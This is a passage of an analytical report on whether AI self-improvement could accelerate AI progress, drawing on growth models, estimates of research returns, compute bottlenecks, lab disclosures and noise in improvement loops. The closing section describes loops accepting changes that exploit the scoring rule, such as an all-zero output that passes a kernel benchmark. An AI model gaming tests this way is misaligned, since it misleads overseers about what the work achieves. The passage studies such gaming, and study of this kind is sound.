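Cunningham and Shetty call this part of the model a proof of concept and acknowledge several simplifications. They assume that finding one idea doesn't make another easier to find, so people's discoveries never open up new work for agents. They also assume that nobody learns where to look, that agents replace people but don't help them work faster, and that experiments never wait for scarce computing. In the model, each generation of agents finds every idea within its reach before the next arrives. In practice, they expect frequent releases and human discoveries to turn the jumps into a fairly smooth curve.

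The apple-picking model's assumption about discoveries probably matters most here, because self-modifying agents break it. The model holds an agent's reach and speed constant until the next generation. A better editing tool makes other ideas easier to find, so in the model it would have to raise reach or speed during the run.

### What happens when the model changes?

In Zhang and colleagues' original DGM experiments, changing the model improved the agent about as much as a full self-improvement run. On Polyglot, the run raised an agent built on o3-mini from 14.2% to 30.7%. Putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the unmodified agent gave 32.0%, and putting it into the evolved agent gave only 33.3%. Similarly, in Ren and colleagues' comparison, the best agent built on Qwen-3.7-Plus solved 50% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, while the unmodified agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 60%.

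The result on SWE-bench Verified was the opposite. Zhang and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both agents, and it solved 19% of the tasks with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the evolved one. The newer model helped little there without the better scaffold. What an agent can do therefore depends on its scaffold as well as its model. Cunningham and Shetty allow for this when they say that a stalled agent needs either a stronger model or a better harness (their word for the scaffold).

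Upgrading the model mid-run makes the cost curve harder to read. Weng and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 for the first two-thirds of their iterations and the stronger Sonnet 4.5 for the rest. They attribute the fast late gains to the experience their agents accumulated, but the upgrade could have produced much of the speed-up. The upgrade can't explain why their agents finished ahead of DGM's, which got the same upgrade at the same stage. Their best agent contained eight of the nine most useful tools found during the search. DGM's best agent contained five, because DGM had discovered the other four in branches that never shared them.

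On NanoGPT, too, newer models got further before slowing down. These jumps show that a better searcher lowers the cost of reaching a given score, but they don't give the value of *k*. AI companies built the newer models with human research, more data and more computing power, and the jumps don't separate the contribution of earlier agents from those three.

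## How steeply can costs rise before AI progress stops accelerating?

If AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency can take up to twice as much work as the last without slowing progress. After each doubling, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, who can finish twice as much work in the same time.

Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a toy model in which each AI writes one paper a month. At first the hardware can run one AI, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months it can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Costs rise in both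 cases, but progress accelerates in the second because the number of AIs grows faster than the number of papers needed.

The growth equation gives the general rule. When λ is 1, the returns to research, *r*, equal 1/β, and the effort needed for the next 1% gain grows as *A*^(1/*r*), where *A* is efficiency. The next doubling gets harder at the same rate. With full automation and fixed computing, research effort per month grows as *A*. Dividing one by the other gives the time:

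**time for the next doubling = constant × A^(1/r) / A = constant × A^(1/r − 1)**

Each doubling of efficiency therefore multiplies the cost of the next doubling by 2^(1/*r*) and the time it takes by half that.

| r | Cost of each doubling ÷ the last | Time for each doubling ÷ the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 8 | 4 | 29,000 years |
| 0.7 | 2.69 | 1.35 | 4.5 years |
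| 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 6.3 months |
| 3 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 2.7 months |

The first row uses the value of *r* from McNerney and colleagues' model of a technology with three connected parts. When *r* is 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that any number of doublings would fit into about nine months. Efficiency can't become infinite, so the equation must stop applying before then.

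The derivation rests on these assumptions:

- AI does every research task, so nothing waits for a person.
- Total computing stays fixed, and experiments don't run short of it.
- Twice as many AI researchers do twice as much useful work.
- An improvement that makes training cheaper makes AI researchers equally cheaper to run.
- Each gain takes effect immediately.
- *r* stays constant as efficiency rises.

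The third assumption matters less than the others. Relaxing it by lowering λ brings every path closer to steady growth but doesn't move the threshold. If λ is 0.5, an *r* of 1.2 multiplies the time per doubling by 0.94 instead of 0.89, and an *r* of 0.7 multiplies it by 1.16 instead of 1.35.

### Is r above 1 for AI?

Most estimates of *r* compare how fast efficiency has grown with how fast research effort has grown. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reviewed statistical methods for making this comparison and tried them on US productivity, computer chess and other software. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) give later estimates for machine learning. The table uses figures collected in *Efficiency vs Capability in the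 Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which also gives a new estimate.

| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range | Time for each doubling ÷ the last, at central r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields of software | none given | 1–4 | – |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 |
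| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 |

Only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models is entirely above 1. Even summaries of the same work differ. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, uses Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's figure of about 1.25 for software across several fields.

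These estimates are much higher than the values below 0.1 that Kortum reports for industrial productivity, but they depend heavily on the inputs. Tadepalli divides annual efficiency growth of 0.92 (in natural logarithms, so about 2.5-fold) by growth in laboratory staff of 0.86, or about 2.4-fold. The 0.92 pools four estimates that range from 0.09 to 1.17, which would individually give an *r* from 0.1 to 1.4 with the same staff growth. The lowest of the four counts only innovations that help as much in small training runs as in large ones. If total research effort has instead tripled every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, dividing 0.92 by that growth gives an *r* of 0.84, and progress would slow down.

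Ho and Whitfill point out weaknesses in their own estimates. They measured effort in language modelling partly by counting papers in the field, which leaves out ideas from other fields. Language models rely on residual connections, for example, which owe a lot to work in computer vision. Measuring effort only at AI companies leaves out academic research, and because academia has probably grown more slowly, including it would raise *r*. They also doubt that an equation fitted to slow growth in research holds when the number of researchers multiplies within a few years. With enough AI researchers, the equation predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes, although experiments would still take time.

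Their most damaging objection concerns computing, which they estimate makes up about two-thirds of research spending. In the simplest formula for combining labour and computing, multiplying labour while computing stays fixed would then have only a third of the effect, so *r* would have to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate. All the central estimates in the table are well below that.

Tadepalli instead relaxes the assumption of full automation. In that model, people still do some research tasks, and those tasks delay the rest unless their share shrinks quickly. Automating more tasks is not enough by itself, because it spreads a fixed amount of computing over more work. Acceleration therefore requires returns above 1 for both efficiency and capability (the share of tasks AI can do).

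Tadepalli estimates the second, returns for capability, using METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Under Tadepalli's assumptions about how much research work consists of long tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. The estimate is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. In 49% of simulations, both returns exceeded 1. Tadepalli warns against treating this figure as the probability of an acceleration, because the simulations draw on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

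### Why a run's curve doesn't give r

The formal definition of *r* uses all the research effort ever put into a field, while a best-so-far curve from an improvement loop covers only the effort put into that run.

Suppose *r* is exactly 1 and researchers have already put $1 million into a field. A loop that spends $1,000 raises cumulative effort by 0.1%, so efficiency also rises by 0.1%. When efficiency is plotted against the loop's own spending, doubling that spending to $2,000 adds only about another 0.1%, which would put *r* at about 0.0014. The curve looks almost flat even though the true *r* of 1 is high enough to sustain steady exponential growth under full automation.

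Real data from the NanoGPT speedrun show that *r* depends heavily on how much earlier work is counted. METR counted $250,000 of labour, of which $200,000 was spent after record 19. That $200,000 raised the total fivefold and cut training time by a little more than half. Efficiency therefore doubled about 1.15 times while total labour doubled 2.3 times, which gives an *r* of 0.5. If the total also included $5 million for the published research behind the early records, the same $200,000 would have added only 4% to it, and *r* would be about 20.

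A run's curve also understates *r* because the searcher doesn't improve during the run, whereas historical estimates include the effect of better tools and skills. An easy starting point, like Fable 5's on NanoGPT, makes the curve overstate *r*.

Run curves are better evidence about the assumption that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much useful work. On NanoGPT, the strongest agents in METR's test found almost nothing after the first few thousand dollars of spending. Cunningham and colleagues take this as evidence that feedback through cheaper inference (running AI models) is currently weak. If extra copies of an agent mostly repeat earlier searches, as in the apple-picking model, making the agent cheaper to run adds little useful research. Even with an *r* above 1, progress would then accelerate only if the agents also became more capable.

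### The three-elasticity condition

Cunningham and colleagues put that step from efficiency to research effort into their model. They divide the feedback loop into three links and measure each by an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up with human labour and computing held fixed, requires:

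**r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1**

The elasticities multiply because a change passes through each link in turn. If a 1% gain in efficiency raised capability by 2%, and each 1% gain in capability raised research effort by 0.4%, effort would rise by 0.8%. Progress would then accelerate only if *r* were above 1.25.

They quantify the links with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Multiplying a model's training compute by about 2.7 (the number *e*) adds roughly 6.5 points, and they assume an equal gain in efficiency adds the same number of points. With their *r* of 1, progress accelerates if each ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research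 productivity by more than about 15% for progress to accelerate.

They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

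The 9% is a rough average and probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and faster engineers speed up only part of research. The staff were also describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the gain and the 16 points don't quite match. However, the gain per point may have risen recently. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last nine points, each of those points was worth about 15%, which is at the threshold.

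The threshold also moves with *r*, since it equals 1/(6.5*r*).

| r | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point | Total gain needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 140-fold |
| 0.7 | 22% | 34-fold |
| 1 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 1.26 | 12% | 7-fold |
| 1.89 | 8% | 3.7-fold |

With Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models, the current 9% would already be enough to cross the threshold. That combination is probably too generous, because it pairs a paper count with a self-reported productivity gain. But both numbers come from published estimates, so the conclusion that AI is below the threshold isn't secure. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

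With *r* at 1, the three elasticities currently multiply to about 0.56. Feedback can still make progress much faster when this product is below 1. If human staff and computing keep growing at a steady rate and the product stays at 0.56, efficiency eventually grows about 2.3 times as fast as it would without the feedback (1/(1 − 0.56)). Growth then stays at that rate instead of accelerating further, and it slows if staff and computing stop growing.

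### Burtsev's reproduction number

An epidemic grows when each infected person infects more than one other. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

**reproduction number = χ × a / σ**

Here *a* is how much each gain in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, and χ (chi) is the share of that benefit that survives testing, review and integration into the next system. The hardening rate σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder as ability rises. A small extra gain grows from one development cycle to the next if the reproduction number is above 1, and fades if it is below 1.

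In the growth equation, the reproduction number equals Cunningham and colleagues' product of three elasticities. Under full automation with no losses, it is *r*. Burtsev's more distinctive contributions concern the delay before a gain helps the next round of research. However fast research runs, a small lead can't multiply by more than the reproduction number during each delay. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month delay, the lead grows by at most 20% every six months. More staff or computers can't raise that limit unless they shorten the delay or strengthen the feedback.

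Burtsev also lets the hardening rate rise. In the main example, research within one paradigm has a ceiling. The hardening rate has doubled halfway to the ceiling and is ten times its starting value nine-tenths of the way there, so the reproduction number must eventually fall below 1.

The table gives Burtsev's simulated times to human-level general AI and from there to superintelligence, along with the peak reproduction number that the model's formula implies. Burtsev places human-level general AI at 50% of the way to the ceiling and superintelligence at 80%.

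| Recursive gain a | Peak reproduction number | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21 | 53 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 13 | 12 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev set the 24 years in the first row to fit expert surveys and chose the values of *a* to produce different patterns, so these results are not forecasts. They do show that little may change at the threshold itself. With *a* at 3, the reproduction number barely exceeds 1 and falls back below it well before human-level AI, yet the last stage takes 12 years instead of 72. Someone watching only the speed of progress could easily miss the brief period of amplification.

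Several laboratories can also cross the threshold together when none does alone. Suppose each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own improvements and 0.4 from the other's. Their combined number is 1.1. A model of a single company would leave out this effect, which matters because laboratories publish papers, hire each other's staff and use the same software.

### When better AI pays for more research

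The discussion so far has assumed a fixed amount of computing. In practice, better AI earns money, and AI companies spend much of it on computers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this economic feedback in a model of several research sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. In the model, growth accelerates when the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

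The general test puts the elasticities of feedback between sectors in a table and calculates the table's dominant eigenvalue. Acceleration requires an eigenvalue above 1, as with Burtsev's two laboratories. A sector whose own feedback is too weak to make it accelerate alone can therefore still accelerate with the others.

In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues assume full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors. Simulated output heads for infinity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. As in Tadepalli's model, the outcome depends on how fast automation advances as well as how much work AI can already do.

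In Cunningham and colleagues' version of the condition, if the research loop contributes 0.56, the economic loops must add at least 0.44. Counting only the computers used for training, that requires the money available for them to grow by about 7% with each ECI point. A 7% rise per point would be extraordinary for an entire country's output, but much less so for one company's budget, since revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year. However, nobody has measured how much of that growth comes from better models, and investors still provide much of the money. Computers also take time to build, so this feedback is slower than feedback through software alone.

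### Fast, slow or temporary takeoff

In all these models, the threshold is 1 because the feedback must at least match the rising difficulty of research. Rising costs alone don't rule out acceleration in any of them. The models differ mainly in which kinds of feedback they include and what eventually weakens it.

AI progress can be fast for a while even with *r* below 1, if automation greatly increases the amount of research at the start. At an *r* of 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the last, but Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first takes a month, AI software still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. If the first takes six months, the improvement over a year is less than fourfold. Davidson and Houlden guess that software gains alone have about a 60% chance of packing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of packing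 in more than ten.

A slow takeoff is more likely if automation arrives gradually and the feedback stays below 1. Cunningham and colleagues' current estimate fits that description because in it AI raises the growth rate but can't keep it rising without more people or computers.

A temporary acceleration is plausible in most of the models. In Burtsev's model, it ends as the remaining research gets harder. Cunningham and colleagues also describe growth spurts that end because AI improves only one part of a system. If two necessary processes use equal amounts of computing and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the whole system becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Making that process a hundred times as efficient raises the overall gain only to 1.98, and no further improvement to it can bring the gain to 2. Progress can also accelerate in a narrow area, such as optimising training code, while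 AI's usefulness in the wider economy improves much more slowly.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that standard models miss another limit, the time it takes to complete one feedback loop. In the calculation with *r* at 1.2 and a first doubling of one month, the tenth doubling takes 11 days, but training a new model can take months. If the loop can't get shorter than some minimum, efficiency can't become infinite in a finite time, however large each gain is, though it can still grow extremely fast. Ord considers it plausible that growth would speed up as AI shortens the loop, settle at a much higher steady rate, and finally level off near a ceiling.

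Ord also shows that returns measured over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, unless we assume that the same formula keeps holding. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% could be the start of a rise to infinity, but it also fits a process whose growth rate goes up by ten points every month, which never reaches infinity. An *r* above 1 is evidence for continued acceleration, but the outcome also depends heavily on whether *r* is rising or falling and on how short the loop can get.

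## Do small test loops represent research at the leading laboratories?

Takeoff models describe AI research as a whole, but nearly all the measured cost curves come from loops with cheap trials and a single score. Research at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI is harder to test and score, so its cost per accepted change may follow a different curve.

A realistic test costs far more than a trial in a small loop. If an H100 runs at 40% of its peak speed, a five-minute autoresearch trial performs about 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. A training run of 10²⁵ operations, a plausible size for a leading model, requires about 80 million times as many. At $3 per GPU-hour, the trial costs 25 cents and the full run about $20 million. Repeating Karpathy's 700 trials at that scale would cost about $15 billion.

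Laboratories try most ideas on smaller models and save large runs for the few that look promising. Even so, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs used 10%.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

AI could multiply the supply of research labour much faster than the supply of computers. The extra researchers might design better experiments or learn more from small ones, but at some point they may just be waiting for GPUs. Economists call the ease with which one input can replace another the elasticity of substitution. The table shows what happens to research effort when labour grows a hundredfold and computing stays fixed, if the two start out equally important.

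| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 35 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this number from the spending choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies responded by using far more computing per employee, that suggests computing can replace labor.

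The first specification compares computing per employee with relative prices and gives an elasticity of 2.58, so a doubling of wages relative to the price of computing was associated with about six times as much computing per employee. The second specification replaces raw computing with the number of experiments near the size of the leading models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

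These results lead to opposite conclusions about takeoff. AI software can speed up its own progress on a fixed amount of computing if the elasticity and *r* are both above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, it can do so only if ideas get easier to find as the technology advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. The earlier requirement that *r* exceed 3 assumes an elasticity of exactly 1.

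The available data can't answer this question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was one-third of training computing at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio is different but constant, the first estimate would barely change. In the second estimate, the assumption determines the number of frontier experiments in advance, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. If the first estimate were correctly specified, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

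### Gains that appear only at scale

A small test can also miss how valuable an idea is. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They replaced components of a small modern transformer with older ones and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same loss. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch to transformers from LSTMs (older networks that read text in sequence), they improved it by a factor of 7.9, far below the estimate. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so a loop that multiplies the gains from separate tests can greatly overstate the total.

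The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing to reach an easy loss target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold improvement to the transformer and a 3.7-fold improvement to a better balance between model size and training data. All the other changes they counted together contributed a factor of 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes whose benefits depend on scale account for 88% of the total improvement.

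So a loop that tests only tiny models could rank the decade's most important idea as merely good. Some ideas may even hurt small models and help large ones, and the loop would reject them. The factor of 352 is uncertain, though. The largest transformer tested had only 29 million parameters, so a modest error in the measured trend would greatly change the estimate at 2023 scale. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap.

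If this pattern continues, a fixed supply of computing would limit progress in algorithms as well as the number of experiments. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which better algorithms stop helping until training runs grow large enough to use them. But they also suggest that researchers found so many improvements that work at large scale because their computing kept growing, so a laboratory with fixed computing would look for different ones.

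Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that the effect counts against acceleration but expects it to be small, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and training budgets change much less in a few months than in a decade. This argument relies on a guess about private measurements, and it doesn't apply to estimates of *r* based on many years of published models.

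Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a result from a different kind of research that didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A group of Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. That money paid for a result on the small problem, so the cost of one that works in production is unknown.

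### Goals without a score

People also chose that problem and wrote its scoring rules. Anthropic considers Claude at least as good as skilled researchers at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still far behind in choosing goals. It tried to measure this judgement using 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which knew how the session ended, compared the proposal with what the researcher had done. Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% the following April. Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, so the increase is more informative than either score.

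Even a good set of tests doesn't measure every quality of the software. METR's *Notes* report that maintainers who reviewed agent-written patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified would have rejected about half of them. That rejection rate alone roughly doubles the cost of each usable patch.

Results also depend on how much room for improvement the starting code has. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But when METR started agents from a NanoGPT record that people had spent two years improving, the best agent gained only about 1.5%. Much of a laboratory's code is probably closer to the NanoGPT case, and kernels also have hard limits. Work on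 architectures and training data has no such obvious ceiling, but its tests are the slowest and depend the most on scale. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect any acceleration to come first in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics.

### What have the laboratories disclosed?

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

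Merged code counts accepted changes but doesn't measure *g*, the gain from each one. When code becomes easier to produce, people also commission work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that nearly eliminated one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface. The engineer in charge thought the fixes would have taken a person four years. They were useful, but they don't make the next model more capable.

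Coding is also only part of research, and estimates of the actual speedup vary. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimates a speedup of about 1.6 times for research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's notes that an eightfold rise in merged code implies that individual researchers' speed more than doubled. Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold speedup.

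OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of research computing used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months, which means it started at 1% or less. This share measures computing use, and OpenAI cautions that it doesn't measure research progress on its own. If useful results grew by a smaller factor than the computing used to produce them, the computing used per result went up.

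On NanoGPT, one of OpenAI's own tests of self-improvement, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.7%, up from GPT-5.5's 2.7%, while the cheaper Terra scored 14.5%. Despite these gains on a small test loop, OpenAI judged that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Vladimir Nesov, replying in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), pointed out that "most" means the largest models may have used more.

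Kaplan's account makes research on algorithms look more important, but it doesn't show that small loops can do that research. A budget of 10²⁵ operations is still about 800 times the 2023 budget in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, so the gains may well depend on scale. Kaplan also describes computing as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. "Algorithmic" covers every gain that doesn't come from using more computing for training, including better data and reinforcement learning, whether a person or a machine found it.

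The timing of recent progress also leaves it unclear whether AI agents are speeding up research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the forum writer nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may have sped up later simply because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. If AI agents were the cause, we would expect OpenAI to have sped up again too.

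### Have discoveries sped up?

Public discoveries provide evidence that doesn't depend on what companies choose to disclose about themselves. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for changes in the pace of discovery in security, mathematics and algorithms, and found that it had sped up sharply in security.

| Software | Vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 | In 2026, up to |
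|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) |

Many of the newly found vulnerabilities were minor. In cURL, 12 of the 15 credited to AI were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. Across all software, the number of disclosed vulnerabilities rose 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the number known to have been exploited rose 10%, although exploitation often comes later.

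METR thought that research in mathematics had probably accelerated, but that the acceleration was hard to measure. Monthly preprints in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July, but counting preprints, like counting merged lines of code, doesn't measure discovery. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found no sign that papers contained more results than before or that theorems contained fewer errors. Across several well-known lists of open problems, METR counted three problems that AI had helped to solve by August.

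That count was soon out of date. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results in October, and in November Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on three of METR's lists. The evidence that mathematics is accelerating is now much stronger than it was in METR's August data.

METR found no clear change in the pace of algorithmic improvement across seven long-running series, including NanoGPT, and AI had contributed little or nothing to most of them. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year. Four annual releases of Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, brought speedups of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6%. METR found the lack of a clear change puzzling because language models had been setting records on individual optimisation problems. The NanoGPT record has since fallen steeply with Brunborg's method, but this is only one idea in one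 contest.

None of these series includes spending, so progress could be accelerating even as costs rise. Böhme and Falk's fuzzers found bugs at a steady rate only when the number of machines grew exponentially. Anthropic alone has pledged up to $100 million in model use for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and METR lists heavier spending as one possible reason why security has progressed faster than other fields. Its other possible reasons are that AI may be better suited to some fields, that the data are uneven, and that companies keep algorithmic improvements secret.

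### Weak searchers or easy problems?

Secrecy is a good reason to think that public loops understate what AI can find. Laboratories have stronger models than outsiders can test, and Anthropic deliberately limits how much Claude Fable 5 helps with developing leading language models, so its results on NanoGPT may be lower than it could achieve without those limits. METR quotes OpenAI's statement that work GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored made generating text over 15% more efficient, a sizeable gain on a production system. The autumn's proofs also show that a better searcher can solve problems that every earlier attempt had failed to solve, which nobody would have predicted from a fixed searcher's curve.

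But small loops need little compute in mathematics and security because a computer can check a proof or run an exploit without training a model, and the answer doesn't change with scale. The optimisation contests are closer to AI research, and progress on their public record has barely sped up. A laboratory choosing an architecture for its next large model lacks the fixed target and fast test that even these contests have.

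The stronger evidence is that small test loops make ordinary, confirmed gains look less expensive than they are at the leading laboratories. Gains shrink when changes are applied to larger models, reviewers reject many changes that pass the tests, and each confirmation at scale is expensive. Small loops are a much poorer guide to rare, large discoveries, because they can miss ideas like the transformer whose value appears mainly at scale. How much that matters for takeoff depends on how much of a laboratory's research an AI can learn to check at low cost, either by predicting the results of large runs from small ones or by finding better tests.

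## Which measurements would show diminishing returns early?

The number of accepted changes, the easiest figure to read from a loop's log, is a poor guide to diminishing returns because a loop with a noisy test also accepts changes that do nothing.

Noise alone can make a loop's best-so-far score rise quickly and then flatten, just as it does when the loop runs out of real improvements. Suppose a loop runs 700 trials, none of the changes has any effect, and scores vary by a standard deviation of 0.5% from run to run. On average, the best of the 700 will look about 3.1 standard deviations better than the baseline, an apparent gain of 1.6%. A loop that keeps every new best would accept about six of these worthless changes, roughly half of them in the first 30 trials.

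When changes do have real effects, the question is how much of the winner's lead over the average candidate is luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a formula from animal breeding:

**real share of the winner's lead = s² / (s² + e²)**

Suppose a loop tests 16 candidate changes. Their true effects have a standard deviation *s* of 1 point, the noise has a standard deviation *e* of 2 points, and the average candidate makes the program 1 point worse. The best-looking candidate will score about 4 points above the average, so it will seem to improve the program by 3 points. Only a fifth of the 4-point lead is real, so the loop accepts a change that actually makes the program about 0.2 points worse.

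Hu and Tang measured how much a loop's test score overstated its accuracy on new questions. In their loops, small Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions, classifying bank customers' queries and solving school mathematics problems. Each round produced four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of test questions. With 16 questions in that set, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 questions the loop never used. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

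False gains matter most late in a run, when real ones are rare. Hu and Tang restarted a newer model from an instruction that was already good. In the first four runs on each of two tasks, the reported gains in loops with 16 questions averaged 12.5 and 14.1 points, but real accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one task and didn't change on the other.

Reusing the same questions can also make a loop reject real improvements. If the current version scored well on those questions partly by luck, a better version may fail to beat it. The acceptance rate would then fall even though improvements remained. Hu and Tang found results that fit this explanation, but couldn't separate it from other causes.

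Stricter acceptance rules didn't solve the problem. On the question-sorting task, a standard significance test lost 7 to 12 points of real gain because it rejected too many useful changes. A separate audit that scored the first and current versions on 64 fresh questions worked better. It cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7 and used a tenth of a small loop's testing budget. Measuring a gain of only a few points would take a few hundred questions.

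Theoretical bounds can exaggerate the bias from choosing a winning model on the test data. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured this bias in automated model searches. It grew with the number of candidates but reached only 0.27 accuracy points, about a fifth of the theoretical bound.

### Changes that pass the tests but don't help

Repeated runs can expose a lucky score, but they can't expose a change that exploits the scoring rule, because it scores well every time. For example, an all-zero output that passes a kernel benchmark once will pass again on every rerun. Catching such a change takes a different test or a reviewer.

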